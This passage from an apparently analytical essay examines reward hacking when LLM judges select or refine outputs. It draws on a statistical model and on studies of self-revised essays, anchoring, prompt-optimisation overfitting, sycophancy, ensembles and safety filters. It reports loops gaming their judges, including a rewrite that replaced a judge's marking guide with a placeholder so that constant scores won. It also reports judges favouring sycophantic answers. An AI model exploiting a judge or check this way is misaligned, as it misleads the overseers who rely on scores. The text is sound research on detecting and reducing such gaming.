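| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.03 | 2.04 | 2% |
| All five | | 0.92 | 9.85 | 9% |

*Expected gains per round of best-of-4 when the variance of quality halves each round.*

Quality's share of the total gain falls from 20% after the first round to about 9% after the fifth. The bias gain per round rises slightly because the variants become more alike in quality, so the judge's choice depends more on the bias feature. Further rounds would never raise the total quality gain above 0.96, but each would add about two points of bias. This change is hard to see in the judge's score, which rises by 2.3 points in the first round and still by 2.1 in the fifth.

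Bias may instead stop increasing before quality does, because of a word limit or a cap on the score. If the variance of bias halves each round while the variance of quality stays the same, quality's share of the total gain rises from 20% to 45%. The share stays at 20% if both variances halve each round.

A rewrite may also keep only some of the padding it inherits. If each rewrite dropped half of it and quality kept its full variance, the bias gain after five rounds would be 3.6 instead of 9.2, and the genuine share would be 39%.

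### Essays revised for their own grader

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) compared a judge's scores with human ratings over five rounds of rewriting. They started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One language model played both author and judge, with different instructions for each role. The judge gave written feedback and marks from 1 to 10 for conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style, plus an overall mark. The author revised the essay in response.

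Three human raters, from a team of 23 native English speakers with a background in the humanities, graded each version using the same marking guide. No rater saw two versions from the same sequence. Pan and colleagues also had the model grade each version as an "offline" judge, which saw that version without the earlier exchange.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar marks. The judge's marks then rose well above the human marks, and they stayed high in the last round, when the human marks fell. Conventions was the only criterion on which both the judge and the raters saw continued improvement. On the others, the human marks levelled off after one rewrite or declined in the last few rounds. This resembles the calculation with shrinking variance, since a model can quickly fix an essay's grammar, and then little is left to improve except the essay's manner.

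One published example is an essay about a student whose choral speaking team fails to turn up for practice. The judge asked for deeper reflection on the broader implications, and the author added a closing passage "emphasizing the importance of building trust and inspiring others, rather than coercing them". The essay had already made this point, but its mark for depth rose from 7 to 9. In the next round the author returned the essay unchanged, and the judge lowered depth to 8 and details from 9 to 7, so single marks were also quite noisy.

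Unlike in best-of-N, the author in this experiment wrote only one revision per round and always kept it, so the judge influenced the text through its feedback instead of by choosing between candidates. Feedback can influence the text more strongly than selection because it shows the author what the judge rewards.

### The effect of shared context

The offline judge was the same model reading the same essays, yet its marks stayed close to the human ones. A fixed preference for a certain kind of prose therefore cannot account for most of the inflation in GPT-3.5's marks. The extra marks depended on the judge having seen the earlier exchange. This also counts against Pan and colleagues' suggestion that author and judge, being one model, are misled by the same shortcuts and drift towards essays that both misjudge, because the offline judge should then have misjudged those essays too.

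They also varied how many earlier rounds each role's context included. When both roles had one round, or both had three, the judge's scores diverged from the human scores, and the gap was larger with three. When one role had one round and the other had three, the gap was not statistically significant. The amount of context can't explain this, because the unequal settings gave one role more context than the setting where both had one round.

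With only 23 essays per setting, a gap that is not statistically significant may still be real. It is also not obvious why a judge that is given three rounds should mark fairly if the author is given only one. The comparison with the offline judge is the stronger evidence.

GPT-4 inflated its marks less. Human marks lagged behind the judge's in the middle rounds but were rising by the end, so rewriting seems to have helped. Both models are now old, and the study doesn't show how large the effect is in 2026 judges.

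### Judges that see an earlier score

A loop often stores the last version's score next to the text, where the judge can read it. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested how such a record affects grading by having eight models grade 20 fixed answers from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. Each judge saw an answer alone, with a note that it was a revision, or with a note that also gave an attempt number and a prior score. The prior scores were random and always below 4.

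Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when they saw a prior score. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and almost nothing for Llama-3.3-70B. The share of answers passed fell by 22 percentage points with Claude as the judge and by 14 with GPT-4.1. The attempt number may have contributed, since it always appeared with the score.

The size of the prior score mattered only in some cases. For one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average fell from 5.00 to 4.36, and the drop was almost the same whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. For one summary, GPT-4.1's marks rose by about 0.27 for each additional point of prior score. Telling it to ignore the record removed this effect of the prior score's size but not the overall drop, and asking for step-by-step analysis increased the drop from 0.43 to 0.63.

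Earlier verdicts also affected decisions with a known answer. Kapetanovic and colleagues used compliance-system messages that people had sorted into three classes. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 22% of these errors when it saw only the message, and 11% when it also saw the wrong label. On 219 other messages, an invented wrong label lowered its accuracy from 76% to 68%. Here the instruction to ignore the record did help, reducing the estimated loss of accuracy to zero.

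Within one round of best-of-4, all variants have the same history, so anchoring should shift their scores by about the same amount and not affect which one is chosen. Anchoring does harm when a loop compares scores across rounds or against a fixed pass mark. A low score in the first round could then keep an improved text from passing. All the earlier scores in the experiment were below the pass mark, so it can't show whether a high earlier score pulls later ones up, which inflation like that in the essays would require.

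### Instructions rewritten to please a judge

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report on loops that improve the instructions of working agents, describes a judge that favoured certain vocabulary. The agents reviewed contracts, and an LLM judge checked whether an agent's explanation of a fault matched a human reviewer's. The model rewriting the instructions eventually produced a version that made the agent wrap every explanation in stock phrases containing the judge's favoured terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in finding faults did not change.

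If precision is the right measure of quality, none of that gain was genuine. But the evidence is thin. The compliance suites had at most 19 cases each, and no single total of 19 or fewer can produce both 23.1% and 80.0%, so the two rates must come from different sets of cases. Precision also measures only whether the agent found the right faults, not how well it explained them.

A loop can also exploit faults in the program around the judge. Wahi describes a loop that rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the entire marking guide with a placeholder. The scoring program could no longer read the judge's replies, so it recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. Constant 3s were slightly closer to the reference ratings than the judge's real marks (an average error of 0.92 rather than 0.96), so the loop kept the rewrite.

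In another case, the test set was too small. Wahi tuned a judge on 15 code directories until it matched the reference rating for 80% of them. On all 54 directories it matched 52%, which implies about 41% on the 39 it had not been tuned on. Some of the drop may reflect a change of rater, because engineers had rated the 15 and a model had rated the 39, and the rest is due to luck on a small sample.

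### A small test set, used again and again

Hu and Tang, whose rewritten instructions provided the earlier test of the noise formula, also tracked this kind of error through whole loops. Their tasks have known answers, so the only error in a score comes from the limited number of questions. In each round, a Qwen model saw four questions it had got wrong and wrote four new versions of its instruction. The loop replaced the current instruction with the best new version if that version scored higher, a rule called greedy acceptance. It used the same test questions in all 20 rounds, as most such systems do.

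The main experiment tested hypotheses fixed in advance on four combinations of model and task, with eight runs each. The tasks were GSM8K, TREC (classifying questions into 50 types) and Banking77 (classifying bank customers' messages). Another 600 questions served as the held-out measure.

| Model and task | Held-out gain, 16 questions | Held-out gain, 256 questions | Excess score, 16 questions | Excess score, 256 questions |
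|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

*Results of greedy acceptance in percentage points, from Hu and Tang. The excess score is the final instruction's score on the test questions minus its held-out accuracy.*

The final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. On TREC the larger set also led to better instructions. On the other tasks there was little to gain with either set.

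Most rewrites after the first round made the instruction worse. In runs where Hu and Tang checked every rewrite on the held-out questions, only 4% to 39% of the later ones improved on the current instruction, and the average effect ranged from −0.2 to −13.5 points. The first rewrite often helped on TREC because the starting instruction was a single sentence. The model with five equal rounds is too optimistic here because the average later rewrite is worse than the instruction it revises, and selection has to make up that loss before it gains anything.

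Noise can make a harmful rewrite look good. If a rewrite lowers true accuracy by 5 points and the noise in its measured gain also has a spread of 5 points, it will still score higher than the current instruction 16% of the time. In those cases, the loop records an average gain of 2.6 points while accuracy drops. With 16 questions, the noise in these experiments had a spread of roughly 4 to 11 points.

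### Luck that stays in the score

When every round reuses the same 16 questions, an instruction that happens to suit them keeps its advantage, and its descendants may inherit part of it. If the loop drew new questions every round, a lucky winner would lose that advantage at the next test. Excluding the starting instruction's own luck, the excess with 16 questions averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds, 11.8 in rounds 4 to 10 and 13.6 after that. With 256 questions it reached only 1.7.

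Later rewrites also have to beat the lucky score. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. It could block real improvements, but it could also protect the current instruction when most rewrites are harmful. In one test with three runs, drawing new questions every round raised the number of accepted rewrites from 16 to 33, but the final held-out gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. The runs with new questions also had fewer usable rewrites per round, so the comparison is only suggestive.

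Two widely used tools for improving instructions, GEPA and MIPROv2, showed the same overstatement. GEPA evolves instructions by having a model reflect on failures, and MIPROv2 searches among a fixed set of proposed instructions. Both return the candidate with the best score on a validation set.

| Tool and task | Questions | Reported gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 45.0 | 18.5 |
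| GEPA, TREC | 256 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 22.5 | 3.7 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 256 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

*Gains over a one-sentence instruction in percentage points, from Hu and Tang.*

With 16 questions, 41% of GEPA's reported gain was real on TREC and 16% on Banking77. When GEPA started from an instruction that was already good, it reported a gain of 25 points on both tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 points on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77. These figures concern the scores that GEPA uses for selection. The paper that introduced GEPA reports results on separate test sets, so these figures are not evidence against its published gains.

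Using a small set of questions did not make GEPA's instructions measurably worse. With the same number of test calls, GEPA could try about 91 candidates on 16 questions but only 9 on 256, and the extra search apparently made up for the noisier choices. MIPROv2 had the same proposals with either set size, and on TREC the larger set doubled its real gain.

### Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite

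Statistics suggests a simple correction. Let rewrites have an average true effect μ and a spread of true effects s, and let the measured gain g contain independent noise with spread e. By the regression in the worked model, the expected true effect of a rewrite is

μ + (g − μ) × s² / (s² + e²)

This is positive only if

g > −μ × e² / s²

If the average rewrite does harm, μ is negative, and the loop should accept a rewrite only when its score rises by more than a threshold above zero. With μ = −5, s = 7 and e = 8, the threshold is 6.5 points. If a larger test set reduces the noise e to 2, the threshold falls to 0.4.

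The correction worked for single decisions on new questions. With 16 questions, a rule of this type, using values of μ and s estimated from earlier runs, raised held-out accuracy by 0.77 points per decision compared with greedy acceptance, mainly by accepting 8% of the time instead of 44%.

The advantage disappeared over whole runs. The same type of rule ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average (95% interval from 4.3 below to 0.1 above). Choosing a rewrite on half of the questions and confirming it on the other half ended 1.6 points below greedy acceptance. A standard significance test accepted only three rewrites in sixteen runs on TREC and lost 7 to 12 points of available gain. Lock-in is a plausible reason, since a current instruction that scored well by luck already sets a high threshold and a strict rule raises it further, but Hu and Tang did not isolate the cause.

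Scoring the starting and current instructions on separate questions makes the reported gain more accurate without changing the loop. With 64 questions not used in selection, the reported gain was no longer overstated on average, and its typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still about as large as the average real gain from a loop with 16 questions, so detecting a gain of a few points takes several hundred separate questions.

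Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a more elaborate check. After the search ends, they freeze a shortlist of candidates and repeatedly split a new set of questions in two. They use one part to set a weight for each candidate and the other to measure performance, then average over the splits to get an estimate with a confidence interval. But in their main experiments the weights are nearly equal. Two candidates with accuracies of 70% and 60% would get weights of about 52% and 48%, for an estimate of about 65%. The estimate therefore reflects the performance of a near-random pick from the shortlist more than that of the winner a team would use.

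### More questions, same judge

All of these checks assume that the score on a new question is right on average. When an LLM judge supplies the score, adding questions reduces the noise but not the bias.

Suppose a team chooses among versions of an instruction by their average judge score over a set of questions. Across the versions, quality has a spread of 1 and the judge's bias has a spread of 2. The score on a single question also includes noise with a spread of 12. Averaging over 16 questions reduces that noise to 3, and averaging over 256 reduces it to 0.75.

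| Questions | Share of the gain that reappears on new questions | Genuine share |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 36% | 7% |
| 256 | 90% | 18% |
| No limit | 100% | 20% |

*Expected shares for one round of selection when the same judge scores the new questions.*

With 256 questions, less than a fifth of the gain is an improvement in quality. The result still looks solid because nine tenths of the gain reappears on questions the loop never used.

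Wahi's largest suite shows how easily this happens in practice. It had 100 contract cases, 81 for improving the agent and 19 held out. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the first group and by 10.5 on the second, which Wahi regards as the best evidence in the report that an improvement was general. But the rise on the held-out group amounts to only two cases. An LLM judge also decided every pass in both groups, so even a much larger held-out set could not have shown whether the agent had merely learned to write what the judge likes.

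## What reduces the bias-driven share

The genuine share in the worked model is σ_Q² / (σ_Q² + σ_B²), which does not depend on the number of candidates, rounds or test questions. To raise it, a team has to shrink the bias spread σ_B relative to the quality spread σ_Q. The bias spread is the judge's weight on the bias feature times the feature's variation between candidates, so a team can reduce it by changing the judge, the candidate pool or both. Several well-known remedies weaken the selection instead, which does not change the share in the normal model.

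### Changing what the judge rewards

Because the formula squares the spreads, slightly reducing the judge's weight on the bias raises the genuine share only a little. For the judge with σ_Q = 1 and σ_B = 2, cutting that weight by a tenth raises the genuine share from 20% to 24%, halving it raises the share to 50%, and cutting it by three quarters raises it to 80%. Overcorrection can undo the benefit. If a length correction subtracts twice the right amount, the judge penalises extra words as strongly as it used to reward them, and the genuine share falls back to 20%.

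Length regression reduces the weight a judge gives to one feature, length, and a judge gives less weight to how plausible a candidate looks if it commits to its own answer first. Instructing the judge takes less effort than either method. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tried an instruction against sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

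Sharma and colleagues used the reward model from the training of Anthropic's Claude 2 as one judge. They made a second judge from the same model by adding a short exchange before every conversation, in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. A version of Claude 1.3 wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and each judge selected a winner from pools of 1 to 32 answers. They then measured how often the winners praised an argument because the user liked it, gave in to a user's wrong guess, or repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

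The instructed judge consistently chose less sycophantic answers than the ordinary judge. But the ordinary judge also reduced the last two kinds of sycophancy as the pool grew, even though it sometimes preferred a sycophantic answer to a truthful one in direct comparisons. This can happen if sycophantic answers also tend to be worse in ways that lower their scores. Suppose the credit for sycophancy has a spread of 0.3 and a correlation of −0.6 with quality, which has a spread of 1. The covariance of this credit with the score is 0.3² − 0.6 × 0.3 = −0.09, so winners are less sycophantic than average even though the judge rewards sycophancy. At this correlation, selection would increase sycophancy only if the spread of the credit exceeded 0.6.

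In a harder test, a model told to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 replies to each of 266 user misconceptions. For the most difficult misconceptions, the ordinary judge chose a reply that agreed with the user about 75% of the time. An ideal judge that always prefers a truthful reply would have done so about 25% of the time, because some pools contained no truthful reply. The ordinary judge therefore passed over a truthful reply for about half of these misconceptions. Across all the misconceptions, the instructed judge did somewhat better than the ordinary one.

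Correcting the judge doesn't change what the generator writes. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models first learned to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then trained on preferences between answers. On three benchmarks, their sycophancy scores after fine-tuning were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and left it unchanged or lowered it in the other five.

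These scores measure how often a model is sycophantic, whereas best-of-N selection depends on differences between answers to the same prompt. If all sixteen candidates flatter the user equally, the genuine share can be high even though the selected answer is as sycophantic as the rest. In that case, only changing the generator or its instructions would reduce the sycophancy.

The study covers three small models. It also cannot rule out an earlier, indirect influence from preferences, because other models already trained on preferences may have written some of the example answers.

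### Making the candidates more alike

A team can also reduce the feature's variation in the pool without changing the judge. Length is the easiest feature to match because counting words takes almost no compute. For example, if the generator's usual distribution of lengths for a prompt is known, a program can draw answers until eight fall in the middle half of that distribution. This takes 16 draws on average, and the judge scores only those eight.

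| Candidates that the judge scores | Quality gain, σ_B = 2 | Genuine share, σ_B = 2 | Quality gain, σ_B = 1 | Genuine share, σ_B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 0.79 | 20% | 1.25 | 50% |
| 8 from the middle half of lengths | 1.14 | 64% | 1.33 | 88% |
| 4 from the middle quarter of lengths | 0.97 | 88% | 1.01 | 97% |

*Expected results in the worked model when length is the only bias feature and σ_Q = 1, treating the remaining bias as normal.*

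With either judge, discarding half of the candidates raises both the genuine share and the quality gain. Discarding three quarters raises the share further but lowers the quality gain, because the judge has too few answers left to choose from. With the less biased judge, the gain is then smaller than with no matching.

Matching answers on length would lose more quality if length and quality were related. If the best answers to a prompt are long because the question is difficult, a band around the usual length excludes them. Matching on length also doesn't control for tone, formatting or confidence, so these account for a larger share of the remaining differences in score.

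Asking the generator for answers of a fixed length avoids discarding any, but the generator may exceed the limit, as GPT-4 Turbo often did. The instruction may also lower the average quality of the answers. With 16 candidates, halving the bias spread from 2 to 1 raises the quality gain by 0.46, so an instruction that lowers average quality by more than this does harm overall. The instruction may also reduce the spread in quality between candidates. If that spread falls by more than about a quarter, the loss outweighs the benefit of the smaller bias spread.

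Formatting is easier to match, because a program can strip headings, bold type and bullet points from the copies the judge reads and still give the user the original. This stops the judge from rewarding attractive formatting, but also from giving credit for a table that would have helped the reader.

### Averaging several judges

A team can average the scores of several judges instead of correcting one. This removes the biases that differ between them and keeps those they share. Suppose each judge's bias has a variance of 4, of which 2 comes from a preference that all the judges share and 2 from preferences particular to each judge. Averaging m judges leaves a bias variance of 2 + 2/m, so

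genuine share = 1 / (3 + 2/m)

Quality accounts for 20% of the gain with one judge, 25% with two, 29% with four and 31% with ten. Adding more judges can't raise this share above 33%, because their common preference remains.

Adding judges is also not always the best use of extra judge calls. With 16 candidates, going from one judge to four raises the quality gain from 0.79 to 0.94, for a total of 64 calls. Using those 64 calls to score 64 candidates with one judge gives a gain of 1.05, so this is the better option for answer quality if generating more candidates takes little compute. The genuine share stays at 20%, but the user gets a better answer.

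In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested groups of reward models, called ensembles, using the gold-model approach of Gao and colleagues. They compared three ways of combining the proxies' scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

An ensemble of reward models almost always did better than a single one. In best-of-N with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, true reward did not fall when the ensemble scored each answer by its members' lowest score or penalised disagreement among them. Using the plain average still led to overoptimisation when 25% of the preference labels were wrong.

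The normal model cannot explain this difference. If all judges are equally reliable and their errors are normal, their disagreement adds no information about quality beyond their average score. The advantage of the stricter rules must therefore come from departures from that model, such as an unusual answer that one judge greatly overrates and the others do not. Taking the lowest score eliminates such an answer, but not one that every judge overrates.

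Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced overoptimisation in both reranking and reinforcement learning, but some flaws remained because every member made similar mistakes. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning, which suggests that members with the same pretraining share more of their biases.

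*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduced the computing resources an ensemble needs by giving one reward model three separate outputs, and this also reduced overoptimisation in reinforcement learning. It used three because Coste and colleagues had found no benefit from four or five. In the example above, going from three judges to five would raise the genuine share by only two percentage points.

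### Weaker selection and the genuine share

Soft best-of-N gives every candidate a chance of winning that depends on its score:

probability of candidate i = exp(λ s_i) / Σ_j exp(λ s_j)

At λ = 0 the choice is random. As λ grows, the rule approaches ordinary best-of-N.

In the normal model, every candidate's expected quality is its score above average times the genuine share. Any rule that uses only the scores therefore divides its gain between quality and bias in the same proportions. In a very large pool, soft best-of-N raises quality by λσ_Q² and bias by λσ_B². With λ = 0.5 and the judge from the worked model, quality rises by 0.5 and bias by 2.0, compared with 0.79 and 3.16 for ordinary best-of-16. The softer rule reduces both gains, but the genuine share is 20% under both rules.

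Weaker selection can improve the result only if the bias-driven share grows as selection gets stronger. This happens when the judge has the wrong target, when its errors are heavy-tailed, or when its errors are larger for worse candidates. In these cases, a team needs to know how strong the selection should be.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose finding the best setting from a sample of answers with both judge scores and trusted quality scores. Their method, HedgeTune, turns the judge scores into ranks u between 0 and 1 and looks for the pool size at which expected quality stops rising:

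∫₀¹ Q(u) (1 + N ln u) u^(N−1) du = 0

The left side is the slope of the winner's expected quality, V(N), from the earlier section on larger pools. The factor 1 + N ln u is positive only for ranks above e^(−1/N), which is 0.94 for 16 candidates. A larger pool therefore helps as long as answers in roughly the top 1/N of ranks are better on average than those below them, where the averages give more weight to ranks that win more often. For soft best-of-N, the best λ is the one at which, among the answers the rule returns, higher-ranked ones are no longer better on average.

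With some judges, true quality has more than one peak or trough as N grows. Khalaf and colleagues state that it has at most one, which would make the best N easy to find. Suppose quality is 0 for answers in the bottom half of the judge's ranking, 1 from there to the top 1%, 0 from there to the top 0.01%, and 1 above that. The selected answer's expected quality rises to 0.93 at N = 6, falls to about 0.06 at N = 450, and then climbs towards 1. A team should therefore plot quality over the full range of N it might use.

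In a simulated test, Khalaf and colleagues drew 60,000 answers to one prompt and used a judge that was perfect except among its top scores, where higher scores meant lower quality. With the top 5% reversed in this way, tuned soft selection achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-N for pools of about 50 or more answers. They also trained proxies with 44 million parameters on a gold model's preferences. Where true reward rose and then fell under best-of-N, tuned soft selection kept it at the peak. Where a proxy's scores conflicted with true reward throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which picks an answer at random.

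### Pessimism and caution

A tuned setting may no longer be right when the prompts or the generator change. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, designed a rule with a guarantee for pools of any size. It gives each candidate the weight

weight of candidate i = max(0, (s_i − c) / β)

where the cutoff c is set so that the weights average 1. A candidate that scores below the cutoff cannot win, and above it the chance of winning rises in a straight line with the score. A larger β makes the rule more cautious. Huang and colleagues call the approach pessimism, because it limits how far selection relies on scores that may be wrong.

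| Judge's score | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft best-of-N, λ = 1 | 64% | 23% | 9% | 3% | 1% |
| Pessimism, β = 1 | 53% | 33% | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Pessimism, β = 2 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% |

*Chance that each rule returns a given candidate from a pool of five.*

Pessimism's linear weighting of scores matters most when one score is far too high. Suppose 999 candidates score 6, and the judge mistakenly gives one bad answer a 10. Best-of-N always returns the bad answer. Soft best-of-N with λ = 1 returns it 5% of the time, and pessimism with β = 1 returns it 0.5% of the time.

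Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound of Huang and colleagues on how far best-of-N can fall short of a better model is

shortfall ≤ C/N + √N × ε

where ε is the judge's typical error on ordinary answers and C measures how rarely the generator writes answers as good as the better model's. The second term grows without limit as N rises. The corresponding bound for pessimism has no term that grows with N, so for a fixed β the rule can never fall below a certain level of quality. With the best settings, the worst-case shortfall is proportional to ε for pessimism and to ε^(2/3) for best-of-N. On GSM8K, accuracy under best-of-N rose and then fell, while accuracy under pessimism kept most of its gain.

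The guarantee describes the worst case. Sriraman and Block note that in Huang and colleagues' experiments, best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly did better than pessimism or needed fewer candidates. Pessimism is therefore most useful when a team cannot find a good N. It still needs a suitable β, although Huang and colleagues found that performance hardly declined as N grew at any β they tested.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that pessimism of this kind is too conservative, because it holds back good and bad high-scoring answers alike. Their alternative, caution, subtracts a penalty from the score of each unusual answer, then selects the answer with the highest adjusted score. To measure how unusual an answer is, they train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. The penalty is the network's prediction error,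 which is large when an answer is unlike those it trained on.

In the main experiments, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated up to 512 answers per problem, and the judge was OASST, an open reward model. The penalty network was trained only on answers to GSM8K problems.

| Benchmark | Judge's score only | Score minus penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
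| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

*Percentage of selected answers that were correct, at the best pool size and at N = 512, from Yu and colleagues.*

The caution penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and some of it on the other two benchmarks. On those two, ignoring the judge and picking the most ordinary answer worked even better, so using the judge's score made the selection worse. Guessing would score well above 1.7% on BigBench-Hard, because many of its questions have only a few possible answers, so the answers the judge scored highest may often have lacked a readable final answer. If so, the penalty works partly by detecting broken formatting.

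Caution penalises unusual answers. Unlike soft selection, it changes the order of the candidates, so it can improve the genuine share even in the normal model if the judge tends to overrate unusual answers. However, it also penalises answers that are unusual because they are exceptionally good.

### Choosing a robot's actions

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, the study of robot models mentioned earlier, uses a physics simulator as the judge. It covers 60 simulated cases of tasks such as placing an apple on a plate without touching nearby obstacles. A model proposes up to 75 short movement sequences, and the judge predicts the result of each and scores it for progress and safety. The researchers introduced controlled errors by giving the judge either noisy object positions or an arm that responds too weakly or too strongly.

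Going from one candidate to 75 with these faulty judges raised the rate of safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%. An error-free judge raised it to 49.8%, so the faulty ones kept about half of the improvement. They were less effective at reducing safety violations, which fell from 10.3% of episodes to 9.1%, compared with 4.5% for the error-free judge. Results on some tasks got much worse. When the robot had to hand over a can of soda, safe completion fell from 50% with five candidates to 10% with 75, although each figure comes from only ten attempts.

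With 75 candidates, soft best-of-N raised average safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% with the weakly responding arm and from 47.8% to 52.2% with the strongly responding arm. With noisy positions, it rose only from 44.5% to 45.8%. Each figure comes from 600 attempts and the best of four settings, so chance may account for some of the improvement.

Two of these results exceed the 49.8% that the accurate judge achieved with ordinary best-of-N. This may also be due to chance. But even the accurate judge's score covers only the next five control steps, so it is an imperfect measure of whether the robot will finish the task safely, and softer selection may have compensated for that as well.

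The researchers also adjusted the judge's weights for progress and safety. Safe completion under soft selection rose from 68% to 86% on tasks that involve a simulated human hand, with a strongly responding arm and 75 candidates. Across 57 cases not used to set the weights, it rose only from 52.3% to 53.9%, and the new weights made both safety and completion worse with the weakly responding arm.

Rejecting every action the judge predicted to be unsafe did not solve the problem. Among the same saved decisions, this rule chose 95 unsafe actions that looked safe when there were five candidates, and 161 when there were 75. The filter and the score relied on the same faulty predictions, so a larger pool contained more unsafe actions that passed the filter and scored well.

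### Safety filters with errors

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied the same combination in language models. One model removes candidates it considers unsafe, and a separate reward model picks the highest-scoring of the rest. Even a very accurate filter can fail in a large pool. If one candidate in a hundred is unsafe, passes the filter and outscores every safe candidate, best-of-N returns an unsafe answer 63% of the time with 100 candidates and 99% of the time with 500.

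In one test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 answers to each of 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful content. Llama Guard 3 filtered the answers, and a separate classifier checked whether those that passed were unsafe. With one candidate, 9.1% of the returned answers were unsafe. With 256 candidates, the figure rose to 13.4% when a reward model called Beaver selected the answer, but fell to 6.8% when a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, selected it.

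The candidates and the filter were identical, so the difference came from how the reward models ranked the answers that passed. In 1.6% of cases, only unsafe answers passed, so neither reward model could have chosen a safe one. In another 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork, a safe answer passed but an unsafe one scored higher.

Wachi and colleagues also tried a version of the pessimistic rule. With Beaver, it kept the rate of unsafe answers closer than ordinary best-of-N did to the rate from picking at random among answers that passed the filter. With Skywork, it returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for ordinary best-of-N. Skywork tended to rank safe answers higher, so weaker selection lost some of that benefit. Weaker selection also cannot remove unsafe answers that the filter lets through; that requires a better filter.

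The prompts were adversarial, so these rates do not apply to ordinary use, and the classifier that defined "unsafe" makes mistakes of its own.

### Measuring the gain separately

Held-out measurement gives an accurate figure for the quality gain but does not change which answer wins. In one robot task with noisy positions, increasing the number of candidates from five to 75 raised the judge's average score for the chosen actions from 0.119 to 0.196. Over the same increase, the accurate simulator's average score for those actions fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The simulator's scores showed that the improvement was false, but the robot had still carried out the actions that the faulty judge chose.

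A modest number of labels can be enough to estimate the genuine share. Suppose a team uses the judge from the worked model with 16 candidates and can measure quality accurately. For each of 100 prompts, it measures the quality of the winner and of a random candidate. The expected quality gain is 0.79, with a 95% margin of error of about ±0.27. Judge scores are easy to collect, so the team can average the reported gain of 3.95 over many more prompts. It can then estimate that the genuine share is between about 13% and 27%, which is enough to show that most of the gain is bias.

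The labels are no longer held out once the team uses them to choose a judge, a pool size or a value of λ. If the team tests ten equally good configurations, each on a separate set of 100 prompts, and keeps the one with the highest measured gain, that gain will be about 0.21 too high on average, which is more than a quarter of the true gain. The team therefore needs fresh labels to measure the gain of the configuration it chooses.
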